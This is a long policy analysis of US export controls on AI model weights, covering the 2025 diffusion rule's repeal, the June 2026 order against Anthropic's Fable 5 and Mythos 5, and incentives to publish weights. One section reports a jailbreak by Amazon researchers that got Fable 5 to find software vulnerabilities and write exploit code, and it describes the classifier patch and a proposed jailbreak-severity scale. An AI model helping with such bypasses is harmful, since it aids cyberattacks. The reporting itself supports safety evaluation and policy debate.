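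They count for much less against a rule that nobody may publish the most dangerous models. Just Security proposes something fairly close to such a rule. Developers would assess each model's risks under independent oversight, and models that could help design biological weapons might go only to vetted researchers. Özcan and colleagues also want the degree of openness to depend on demonstrated safety.

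BIS held that it could wait, watch and act if the risks grew. This works only if somebody tests a model properly before its release. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed four approaches to testing suited to open models and checked whether 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026 met them. Only one family met all four, and most met none. This suggests that developers often lack the evidence they need to decide well whether to publish, though it doesn't mean that any of those models was dangerous.

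The hardest objection to answer concerns developers in other countries. If they publish equally capable models, American restraint may achieve little beyond a delay.

### Custody compared with a duty not to publish

The 2025 rule would have made a copy of the weights held abroad harder to steal and kept a developer from selling one to an unvetted buyer. Most developers already wanted to prevent theft because their business depended on it, so the rule would mainly have held them to a higher standard of security. A duty not to publish would matter instead when a developer wants to release the weights and the government thinks it should not.

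| Event | January 2025 rule | Duty not to publish |
|---|---|---|
| A thief targets a copy stored abroad | Security standards make theft harder | No added protection |
| The developer sends the weights to an Indian company | License required, with a presumption of denial | No effect unless the duty also covers private transfers |
| The developer posts the weights online | Allowed | Forbidden |
| A developer outside US jurisdiction posts an equally capable model | Allowed, and may free closed models from control | No effect |

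Such a duty need not stop anyone from using the model. The most severe option NTIA considered was to keep a model from the public entirely, including through a programming interface. A milder one was to forbid open sharing of the weights but let the public use the hosted model. The hospital in São Paulo could then keep sending its questions to Virginia. Researchers who need to examine the weights would lose more, although the government could give vetted groups access to them under secure conditions.

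The duty would also reach well beyond exports, because Americans could not download the model either. It would need custody rules too, since a thief who steals an unpublished model can post it online. Together, the duty and the custody rules would close the route that the 2025 rule left open for American developers. They would also stop an American release from raising the threshold to 3 × 10^26, as in the example above, but a release from a country outside US control would still raise it.

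## Why was the rule withdrawn, and what remains of it?

The Commerce Department withdrew the rule mainly because of its limits on chips, and nothing remains of its control on weights. The department said it was abandoning the rule days before companies had to start complying. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, until BIS repealed it in November 2026 as part of a new rule about chips.

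### The withdrawal and the repeal

BIS published the rule on January 15, 2025, with most compliance due by May 15. Commerce announced the withdrawal in a press release. In the PDF version, dated May 12, it wrote that it had "initiated" a rescission, and in the web version, dated May 13, that it had "announced" one. Commerce later explained that it had only begun the repeal process, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

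But the instruction not to enforce the rule took effect immediately. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that it came from Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS. Commerce also promised a replacement rule, but the law firm Baker McKenzie noted that the department gave no timeline and did not describe the rule's contents.

The export rule was still legally in effect when GAO issued its decision in May 2026, although President Trump had signed an order on AI policy in January 2025. Some commentators date the repeal to the start of the Trump administration, which the documents do not support.

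BIS had tried to repeal the diffusion rule formally a few months before that decision. It sent a final rule to the White House budget office for review on February 26, 2026, and withdrew that final rule about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The government's regulatory agenda had described the plan as rescinding "portions" of the diffusion rule, so the control on weights might have survived that version.

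The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally repealed the diffusion rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), effective November 19, 2026. In the same document, BIS said it had never enforced the rule.

### Objections to chip limits and to the weights control

Commerce called the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive". It said the rule would burden companies, stifle American innovation and damage relations with the countries in the second of the rule's three tiers. The first tier was the 18 partners, and the third was China and other arms-embargoed countries. The second was most of the rest of the world, according to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. A country in that tier could get a higher chip quota by reaching an understanding with the US government.

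The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), a trade group for American chip makers, had asked for a "significant rethink" that April. It objected that every second-tier country, whether India or Luxembourg, got the same quota of 790 million units of BIS's measure of chip performance, or roughly 50,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips. A single large cloud company could use up a country's entire quota. The association also expected the rule's scheme for vetted data center operators to favor a few giant cloud providers over smaller American ones, and warned that foreign customers would turn to other suppliers.

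The association also complained that BIS had written the rule without formally consulting industry and had left NATO allies such as Poland and Czechia out of the first tier. It counted more than twenty such allies, although there were 19 by the rule's own list. Morrison Foerster reports that the withdrawal came amid protests from both industry and US partners.

The Semiconductor Industry Association did not object to the control on weights in its general comments or its comments on the tiers and quotas. This is only weak evidence of what AI developers thought, since the association's members make chips. But developers had little reason to oppose the control in early 2025, because it covered hardly any models yet and let US companies publish their weights or store them in their own secure data centers abroad.

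Commerce's announcement was mostly about chips too. In the title of its press release, Commerce promised stronger "chip-related" controls, and all three accompanying guidance documents dealt with chips.

The control on weights did have critics. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter, describes policing numbers stored on servers around the world as central-planning overreach. The complaint about second-tier status also applied to weights in principle, because a Polish company would probably have been refused a copy of a covered model. But far more companies wanted to buy chips than wanted a private copy of a frontier model. The control on weights seems to have been withdrawn mainly because it was in the same rule as the chip quotas.

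### Eighteen months without enforcement

From May 2025, the regulations required a developer to get a license before sending a covered model's weights to an Indian company, but the agency that issued licenses had publicly told its staff not to enforce the requirement.

In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether the press release was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act. That law requires agencies to send each new rule to Congress before it takes effect, so that Congress can reject it. Commerce argued that it had only told the public how it would use its enforcement discretion, and that the real decision would come with the formal repeal.

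GAO accepted that the planned repeal was not yet final, but it decided on May 12, 2026 that the refusal to enforce was a rule and that Commerce should have sent it to Congress. Commerce had compared its instruction to a 2018 Justice Department policy of prosecuting everyone who entered the country illegally, which GAO had not treated as a rule requiring submission. GAO rejected the comparison because the Justice Department had changed how often it prosecuted people under an existing law without changing their legal duties, while Commerce had in effect suspended the licensing duties themselves, for every company and with no end date. GAO also pointed out that Commerce expected a "significant positive impact on the marketplace", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that this was an internal matter.

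Enforcement did not resume after the decision, but lawyers now had more reason to urge caution. The law firm Pillsbury advised companies to keep checking exports of advanced chips and covered weights against the diffusion rule. It noted that the government has five years to bring a case under ECRA. In principle, a later administration would therefore have had until June 2030 to bring a case over weights transferred in June 2025.

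Pillsbury also warned about General Prohibition 10 of the export regulations, which forbids handling an item that you know was exported illegally. A cloud provider that agreed to host the Indian company's copy might have been at risk, even if it had exported nothing itself. Companies could have argued that they had relied on the press release, which looks like a reasonable defense, though few would want to be the first to test it in court.

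Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the control on weights was still in the regulations when Commerce issued its directive to Anthropic on June 12, 2026. Commerce relied on a different power to issue that directive.

These 18 months provide almost no evidence about whether a legal control on weights would work. BIS never made anyone get a license, so there is no record of which transfers it would have refused or whether the security standards would have stopped thieves. It is also unknown whether foreign companies would have obeyed a US rule about weights they had trained themselves. Many developers kept their weights private during this time, but they had commercial reasons to do so. The withdrawal is also poor evidence that such a control is unworkable, because Commerce dropped the rule before enforcing it.

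### What the November 2026 rule removed and kept

The new rule was a response to worries about chips reaching Chinese companies. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls it the first policy response to a scandal involving NVIDIA's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) The press release mentions neither model weights nor the diffusion rule.

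Gayed gives an itemized list of what BIS took out. For weights, it includes:

- ECCN 4E091 and the worldwide license requirement attached to it.
- The foreign direct product rule for weights.
- The red flag for US cloud providers with foreign-owned customers.
- License Exception AIA, with its security standards, and the list of partner countries.
- The definition of "model weights".

BIS also removed the worldwide license requirement for advanced chips, the country quotas and the diffusion rule's exception for small chip orders.

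Two pieces of the diffusion rule remain, according to Morrison Foerster, and both concern chips. One is a license exception that lets companies send advanced chips abroad for development, manufacturing or storage. The other is the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

In place of the old chip limits, BIS now requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is a US-headquartered company and the exporter files reports. It also requires a license for chips going to any data center that will supply more than about 750 H100 chips' worth of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries.

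In the rule's summary, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says the repeal formalizes what it announced in May 2025. It gives no separate reason there for dropping the control on weights. BIS still cites the danger that people could use advanced models to develop weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks, now as part of its justification for the new limits on computing power. It gave much the same reasons for controlling weights in January 2025.

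For a recipient that BIS has not singled out, the rules are now stricter about the chips used to train a model than about the model itself. A data center in Malaysia needs a license for chips it will use to train a large model for a Chinese company. But no list entry for weights now requires an American developer to get a license before sending the same company the finished weights of a better model. Other controls might still apply, for example if the company is on a US blacklist or BIS has sent the developer an is-informed letter.

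### Why BIS can change export rules so quickly

A federal agency normally has to propose a rule, invite comments, consider them and explain its decision before the rule takes effect. ECRA exempts most export rules from these steps. It also exempts them from the usual court review, in which a judge can strike down a rule that an agency has not properly justified. Skipping these steps lets BIS restrict an item before buyers can stockpile it, but also lets BIS drop a control as quickly as it adopts one.

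BIS used this freedom both when it issued the rule and when it repealed it. The January 2025 rule took effect two days before BIS published it, and the comment period closed on the day companies had to start complying. The repeal took effect on the day of publication, with comments open until January 19, 2027, so anyone who wanted BIS to keep the control on weights could comment on the repeal only after the control was gone. In its May 2026 decision, GAO had cited the ordinary notice-and-comment procedure when describing the steps Commerce still had to take, but BIS repealed the rule without first going through that procedure.

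Other export controls have changed just as abruptly. In a final rule in the Federal Register (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended license requirements for affiliates of certain restricted companies for one year from November 10, 2025. International Trade Insights' *Trade relations* reports that the suspension was part of a trade deal with China. Two months later, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for certain chip exports to China with case-by-case review. A control on weights that existed only as a BIS regulation could also be given up in trade negotiations.

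Congress can still intervene under the Congressional Review Act, but the Act is a weak check on a president's own policy because a resolution rejecting a rule needs the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Commerce had not sent the May 2025 press release to Congress when Pillsbury wrote about GAO's decision. A more durable control would probably require a statute.

A later administration could restore ECCN 4E091 as quickly as this one removed it. Developers would then have to decide how seriously to take it, given that Commerce abandoned the 2025 rule eight months before the deadline for its security standards. A company that had started early on those standards would have spent money on a requirement that BIS never enforced.

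## What happened when export law was used on a released model in June 2026?

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter that used export law to make it take its two newest models offline, three days after their release. The control lasted 18 days. This is the only time so far that the US has used export law to withhold a frontier model. Anthropic was able to bring the models back online after changing a safeguard and making promises to the government. A customer sued, but the case ended before a judge could rule on whether Commerce had the power to impose the control.

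### The letter

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave only a small number of trusted partners access to it, for cyber defense. Users accessed both as hosted models.

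Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. According to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, Lutnick required a license for any export, reexport or transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located". He threatened criminal and civil penalties and gave no end date. HealSecurity's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026) adds that the requirement covered releasing the models to foreign persons inside the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff. Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models* reports that the company had less than 90 minutes to comply.

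The order did not forbid Americans to use the models. Anthropic shut them off for everyone because it could not check its users' nationality. If it had been able to, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a Canadian security team lost access.

The January 2025 rule had required no license for foreign customers' questions to a model or for the work of a developer's permanent foreign employees, but the June order cut off both.

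### A reported bypass

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate.

Lutnick did not mention the bypass in his letter, and the government's case comes mostly from what current and former officials said elsewhere. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Sacks described the order as a reluctant last resort against a company that had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

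In July, Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, according to S&P Global (2026). When members asked whether BIS had done the evaluation, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in another part of the Commerce Department.

Anthropic gives a different account. On the day of the order, it said the government had so far offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It later tested other models on the same material and found that several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also reproduce the code that exploited one of these flaws.

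If those tests are right, taking Fable 5 offline kept very little from attackers. The company was testing its own product, but its results have some outside support. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, and Gizmodo reports that many signers already used other models for this kind of work every day.

Still, the tests show only what Amazon's researchers got out of the model, and someone with a better version of the technique might have got more. Only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using the abilities of Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* argues that if people could easily get past those safeguards, the risk could be large enough to prompt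 government intervention. Officials who learned of one bypass within days of launch could reasonably worry about others. They could also put a hosted model back online if they turned out to be wrong, but nobody could undo a successful attack on a bank or a power grid.

Anthropic replied that it, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and outside firms had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch, and that none of them had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. This makes a serious flaw less likely, though the company expects somebody will eventually find one.

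The concern about Fable 5 does not explain why Commerce also restricted Mythos 5, which went to chosen partners and had fewer safeguards to bypass. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports a separate worry that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. That worry might have justified removing one or two partners, but the order took the model from everyone using it to defend their systems.

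Other critics objected that Commerce had singled out one company. The Cato Institute argued that if the government thought such restrictions were lawful and necessary, it should have applied them to other developers' models with advanced cyber abilities. The government reportedly had no plans to do so, according to Rozenshtein. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over being labeled a supply-chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the new order. This doesn't prove that Commerce acted out of hostility, but a published standard would have made that suspicion much easier to dismiss.

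### What changed in 18 days

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on June 15, and Semafor describes the talks that followed as intense and daily. In a second letter on June 26, Lutnick lifted the license requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of more than 100 approved US companies and government agencies, for their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff.

According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick wrote that Commerce had evaluated "diversion risks" and that he found the safeguards appropriate. He reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 remained under export control, so Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. Commerce was evidently willing to rely on knowing who the users were.

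Lutnick ended the license requirement for both models in a third letter on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented the customer that sued, lists three promises by Anthropic that appear in the letter: to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to restore the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises, but it set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal.

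Anthropic also changed Fable 5's safeguards, mainly a classifier, which is a smaller AI system that watches a conversation and blocks requests or answers that look dangerous. As a safety margin, Anthropic had already set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. It believed the Amazon bypass had only let through requests within this margin. The new classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time and sends blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, but it also interrupts more harmless coding work.

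Anthropic says CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after this change and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought that of the original safeguards, the new classifier is unlikely to be the whole reason Commerce lifted the control. The promises probably mattered at least as much. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Lutnick gave them as the basis for the decision.

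Some of Anthropic's offers were substantial. It said it would give government evaluators early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, assign technical staff to work with them, and set aside computing power for government research. A government that wants to inspect models before release might value these offers more than a fix for one bypass. But Commerce obtained them by bargaining privately with one company whose main product was offline at the time.

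### How serious must a safeguard failure be?

Commerce never explained how serious a bypass has to be to justify taking a model offline. Anthropic argued that if a narrow bypass is enough, no developer could release a frontier model. Reddie (2026) similarly argues in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that every security system is imperfect, and that a policy demanding perfect resistance to jailbreaks may be incompatible with having useful frontier models.

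Anthropic then began drafting a scale for judging jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposal scores each jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take an attacker beyond what existing tools, including weaker models, already offer?
- For how many different kinds of attack does it work?
- How much skill and effort does an attacker need to use it?
- How easily can someone find out about it?

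By Anthropic's tests, the Amazon bypass would score very low on the first question. That question resembles NTIA's test of marginal risk for open weights, and it likewise makes a given bypass look less serious as freely available models improve.

A scale like this would give a developer and a government a definite measure to argue about. But the companies drafting it have an obvious interest in the outcome, and the proposal does not set a score at which officials could order a model offline. A legal duty would have to specify that score, or at least who decides.

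If a repairable flaw in its safeguards justifies withdrawing a hosted model, it is also hard to defend letting a developer publish the weights of an equally capable model, because nobody could repair its safeguards after release. But the EAR exclude published material. Commerce could therefore take a model with unusually strong safeguards offline, but it probably could not have used the same power against an equally capable model whose weights were already public.

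### The two legal grounds

Lutnick cited one provision of ECRA and one of the EAR. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) gives the most detailed account of both.

Section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. In a letter released by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) on June 18, four House members, two from each party, asked whether Commerce had gone through the statute's required interagency and public notice process before treating the models as an emerging technology and, if not, why it thought it could skip it.

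Kessler told the House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one. He said is-informed letters do not necessarily go through the same process as license applications. That may be a good answer under the EAR provision on such letters, but it does not obviously answer a question about the procedure in section 4817.

The EAR provision, section 744.22(b), lets BIS impose a license requirement by letter when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will be diverted to "military-intelligence" uses or users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. But it says a worldwide requirement covering every foreign person and every use is unprecedented.

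Commerce could reply that a narrower order would be easy to evade. A Chinese intelligence officer can open an account with a Canadian address, and a company that cannot tell its users' nationalities cannot block only the dangerous ones. This is a reasonable argument for some breadth, but it is less persuasive for Anthropic's foreign employees, whose identities the company knew. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Lutnick also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would enable.

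Both grounds depend on export law covering the models. BIS had previously put weights on the control list, but Mayer Brown says BIS had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. Under the legal definition, the models count as technology only if someone needs them to develop, produce or use another item, and Lutnick did not identify that item.

### Is access to a hosted model an export?

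The main legal dispute was whether a foreign user receives an export when a model in the United States answers their question. BIS had considered remote access to software in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014. Its position was that using cloud software from abroad is not an export if the provider does not transfer the underlying technology or source code. Companies have relied widely on these opinions, which were still on the BIS website at the end of June 2026.

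The opinions predate today's AI models, and BIS can change its position, but its written rules support the same conclusion. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that potential access to technology alone is not the "release" that a deemed export requires, because it does not reveal the technology. Fable 5 users see the model's answers but never its weights or code.

Commerce's best reply may be that access allows distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. If a foreign laboratory can copy some of the model's abilities this way, access starts to resemble a transfer. The Harvard Law Review essay answers with an analogy to object code, which the deemed-export rule excludes even though an expert can sometimes work backward from it to the source code. Distillation also requires bulk use, so this argument supports limiting bulk use much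 better than it supports banning an engineer in Toronto from asking one question.

Rozenshtein's alternative theory, that some of a model's answers might be exports, could cover information needed to use software for cyberattacks. It avoids the problem of "release" because the user clearly receives the answer. But Lutnick's order applied to the models as a whole, including their answers about poetry and tax law. To justify that, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

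Commerce has one recent precedent for controlling a remote service. Baker McKenzie (2026) points to 2025 guidance in which BIS warned that giving others access to advanced chips for training AI models could require a license if the training might serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in China and other listed countries. Commerce could cite this warning because it belongs to the same part of the regulations as the June order, but BIS limited it to particular countries and purposes.

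On balance, the claim that ordinary access is an export looks weak. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, went further and said the letter was so badly drafted that it might not restrict access through a chatbot or programming interface. On that reading, the letter covered only transfers of the model itself and perhaps the work of foreign employees, and Anthropic switched off far more than the law required. The company unsurprisingly chose the safer reading, since it had 90 minutes' notice and faced a threat of criminal penalties.

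Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to Commerce. He calls the overall legal framework at least plausible on its face, because weights fit the definition of technology well. But he points out that a control on weights alone would not have affected ordinary users and would have applied mainly to Anthropic's foreign researchers, including some of the people best placed to fix the problem.

### The Remote Access Security Act

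Congress was already considering a bill to give BIS the power that the agency assumed it had in June. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, and it is pending in the Senate Banking Committee, according to The Lobby's bill-tracking page, *Remote Access Security Act*.

The US House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* would add "remote access" to the activities that ECRA lets the government control. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person accessing a covered item over a network from a location other than the item's. Before controlling such access, Commerce would have to determine that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

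Supporters of the bill said that existing law did not cover remote access. Its sponsor, Mike Lawler, said in the House debate that "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items" (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). In an endorsement published two weeks after the Anthropic order, *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), the advocacy group FDD Action still described remote access as a loophole that Congress needed to close.

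These statements are awkward for Commerce, but they would not settle a court case. Judges usually give little weight to a bill that has not become law, and legislators sometimes propose a bill just to make an existing power explicit. The speakers were also thinking of Chinese companies renting advanced chips, not the general public using a chatbot.

If the bill became law, an order like the one in June would have a much firmer basis. It would probably also cover foreign persons inside the United States, because the definition depends on where the item is, not on whether the user is abroad. But the bill would not settle whether a model is a covered item or how serious a safeguard failure must be. It would require Commerce to keep two congressional committees informed about planned regulations, without giving them a veto. The bill does not clearly require the same for a private letter to one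 company.

### A lawsuit without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, a startup in San Jose that makes AI tools for lawyers, sued the government on June 23. It had employees in Canada and had built its platform on Fable 5. According to TechSpot, Legion said that every day without the model eroded its ability to survive. The company asked the federal court in Washington, DC to throw out the order and signaled that it would seek an injunction against its enforcement, according to The Next Web (2026).

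In its lawsuit, Legion LegalTech mainly argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under ECRA. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) notes that Legion also relied on its contractual right to use the model. Legion also claimed that the law protects the model and its output as informational material, which is related to the free-speech objections to controls on publishing weights.

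*Legion LegalTech v. United States* could have produced the first ruling on whether access to a hosted model is an export, but Legion dropped the suit after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Anthropic had chosen to negotiate. A control that lasts 18 days is very hard to test in court, because the people it harms have little reason to keep paying lawyers once it ends. Without a ruling, Commerce could make the same claim about its powers in the next letter.

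### OpenAI's staged launch

That June, the government also limited the launch of an OpenAI model without issuing an order. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked the company to offer GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners at first. According to Axios, this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

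OpenAI agreed. On June 26, the day Commerce partly released Mythos 5, OpenAI opened a preview of GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). It expected a broad release within weeks. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems.

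Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary. President Trump had signed an executive order on June 2 that invited developers to give the government early access to new models for up to 30 days. Spencer Fane notes that the order expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing of AI models. Ten days after the order was signed, the Commerce Department imposed a license requirement on Anthropic.

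It is unclear how freely OpenAI agreed. It had its own reasons to test a powerful model with a small group first, but a competitor had also just lost its two newest products on 90 minutes' notice. In July, a congressman asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary process.

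The staged launch disrupted users much less than the Anthropic order did, because nobody lost a model they already depended on. It also meant the government did not have to defend the theory that access is an export.

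## Why might voluntary withholding fail, and what would a legal duty change?

Voluntary withholding fails as soon as one capable developer publishes its weights. OpenAI could delay the broad release of GPT-5.6 in June 2026 because it alone held the model, and it already had a business reason to keep the weights private. A developer with a weaker business may gain more by publishing. A legal duty would give each developer a stronger reason not to publish and some confidence that its rivals were also holding back.

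### Who gains from publishing

A leading developer sells access to a model that few others can match. If it published the weights, competitors could run the same model on their own servers and charge less. Fortune (2025) gives this as the reason most leading laboratories keep their models private. These companies therefore have a commercial reason to withhold weights as well as a safety reason.

A developer that has fallen behind has less to lose, because fewer customers pay for its model. Publishing may help it in several ways:

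- A free model attracts users who would otherwise pay a leader.
- Researchers may prefer an employer whose work outsiders can study and build on.
- Cheaper AI raises demand for whatever else the company sells, such as chips or advertising.
- A free model of similar quality limits what the leaders can charge.

Meta, the owner of Facebook, long had little commercial reason to withhold its models. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in 2024 that releasing the Llama models did not undercut Meta's revenue as it would for companies that sell access. Columbia Journalism Review adds that Meta, unlike Google, Microsoft and Amazon, had no cloud service of its own to offer its models through, so it gained from letting other companies host them.

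The industry's restraint therefore depends much more on the least restrained developer with a sufficiently capable model than on the leading developers' good intentions or profits.

### Meta's changes of policy

Meta has changed its release policy more than once since 2025. In his July 2025 letter *Personal Superintelligence*, Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In April 2026, Meta launched Muse Spark with closed weights. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) describes this as a clean break from Llama, which had received a middling reaction, though Zuckerberg said that new open models would follow.

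Meta launched Muse Spark 1.2 with closed weights on August 5 (Patience, 2026, *Meta Reopens Its Models*). On August 10, it promised to publish the weights of the model, which Fortune (2026) describes as Meta's most advanced on the market at the time. The weights came out on October 15 under the name Muse Spark Open.

This history only partly supports the incentive argument. By August, Meta was selling access to its models, so it had some revenue to lose, but it promised to publish anyway. It had also released a stronger model, Muse Wonder, three days before Muse Spark Open. AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, an 816B-Parameter Open-Weight Model With 1M-Token Context* (2026) describes Muse Spark Open as the second open-weight model in the series, after the small Muse Glimmer, so Meta had apparently kept Wonder's weights private. A company can withhold the weights of its best model and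 still publish those of a slightly weaker one to compete with other companies' models.

Zuckerberg gives a different reason for publishing, saying that nobody should have too much control over AI. Patience, an industry analyst, sees publishing as a way to get Meta's AI onto hardware the company does not control. Both explanations may be true, but Meta changed course within months, with no change in US law on publishing weights. Baidu similarly reversed course when it moved its flagship models from closed to open.

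Meta also decided for itself whether publication was safe. Meta reports in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that it gave the model extra safety training and that the model met the release thresholds in the company's own framework. It published a summary of the evaluation results with the weights and promised the full report later. Meta may well have been right about this model, but nothing obliges the next developer to set equally strict thresholds.

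### The unilateralist's curse

Voluntary restraint can fail even if no developer cares about money. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group of people who all want what is best for everyone, and each of whom can take an action that affects them all. If each relies on their own judgment, the most optimistic person decides for the whole group. The larger the group, the more likely someone is to badly overestimate the benefits of acting.

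One example is Thomas Austin, a landowner who had a dozen or two rabbits shipped from England to Australia in 1859. Many others could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland, and, like a downloaded file, they could not be recalled.

Suppose ten developers hold equally capable models, and publishing any of them would do more harm than good. Each developer has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging publication wise:

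1. The chance that a given developer holds back is 95%.
2. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.95^10, or about 60%.
3. The chance that at least one publishes is therefore about 40%.

If each of N developers independently has a chance p of misjudging and publishing, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With 20 developers and a 5% chance each, that is 64%.

Bostrom and colleagues assume that each person's estimate of an action's value equals the true value plus a random error. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, an individual has a 5% chance of misjudging a harmful action as beneficial when its true value is about −1.6. Publication is therefore a clearly bad idea in this example, where the individual chance of error is 5%. At a true value of −1, the individual chance is 16%, and the chance that at least one of four people goes ahead is about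 50%.

Real developers don't make independent judgments, because they read the same research and may rely on the same government tests. If all ten always reached the same conclusion, the risk that at least one would publish would stay at 5%. Commercial pressure raises that risk. If nine developers each have a 5% chance of publishing and one struggling company has a 50% chance, it is 68%.

Developers who understand the problem can reduce it without a law. In one version of the model, two people should each act only if they estimate the value at more than 0.54, and four people should each act only if they estimate it at more than 1. A developer should therefore ask why everyone else has held back before concluding that they are all too cautious. This works less well if a developer doesn't know how many others have similar models, or if it wants to publish for profit.

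Bostrom and colleagues also suggest deferring to the law when it would remove the problem. A legal duty could replace ten separate decisions with one made by a regulator. If the regulator had the same 5% chance of wrongly allowing a harmful release, the risk would fall from 40% to 5%.

The drawback is that a single regulator can also block a beneficial release. If ten developers each have a 95% chance of recognizing that a release is beneficial, at least one will almost certainly recognize it, while a regulator with the same judgment will miss it 5% of the time.

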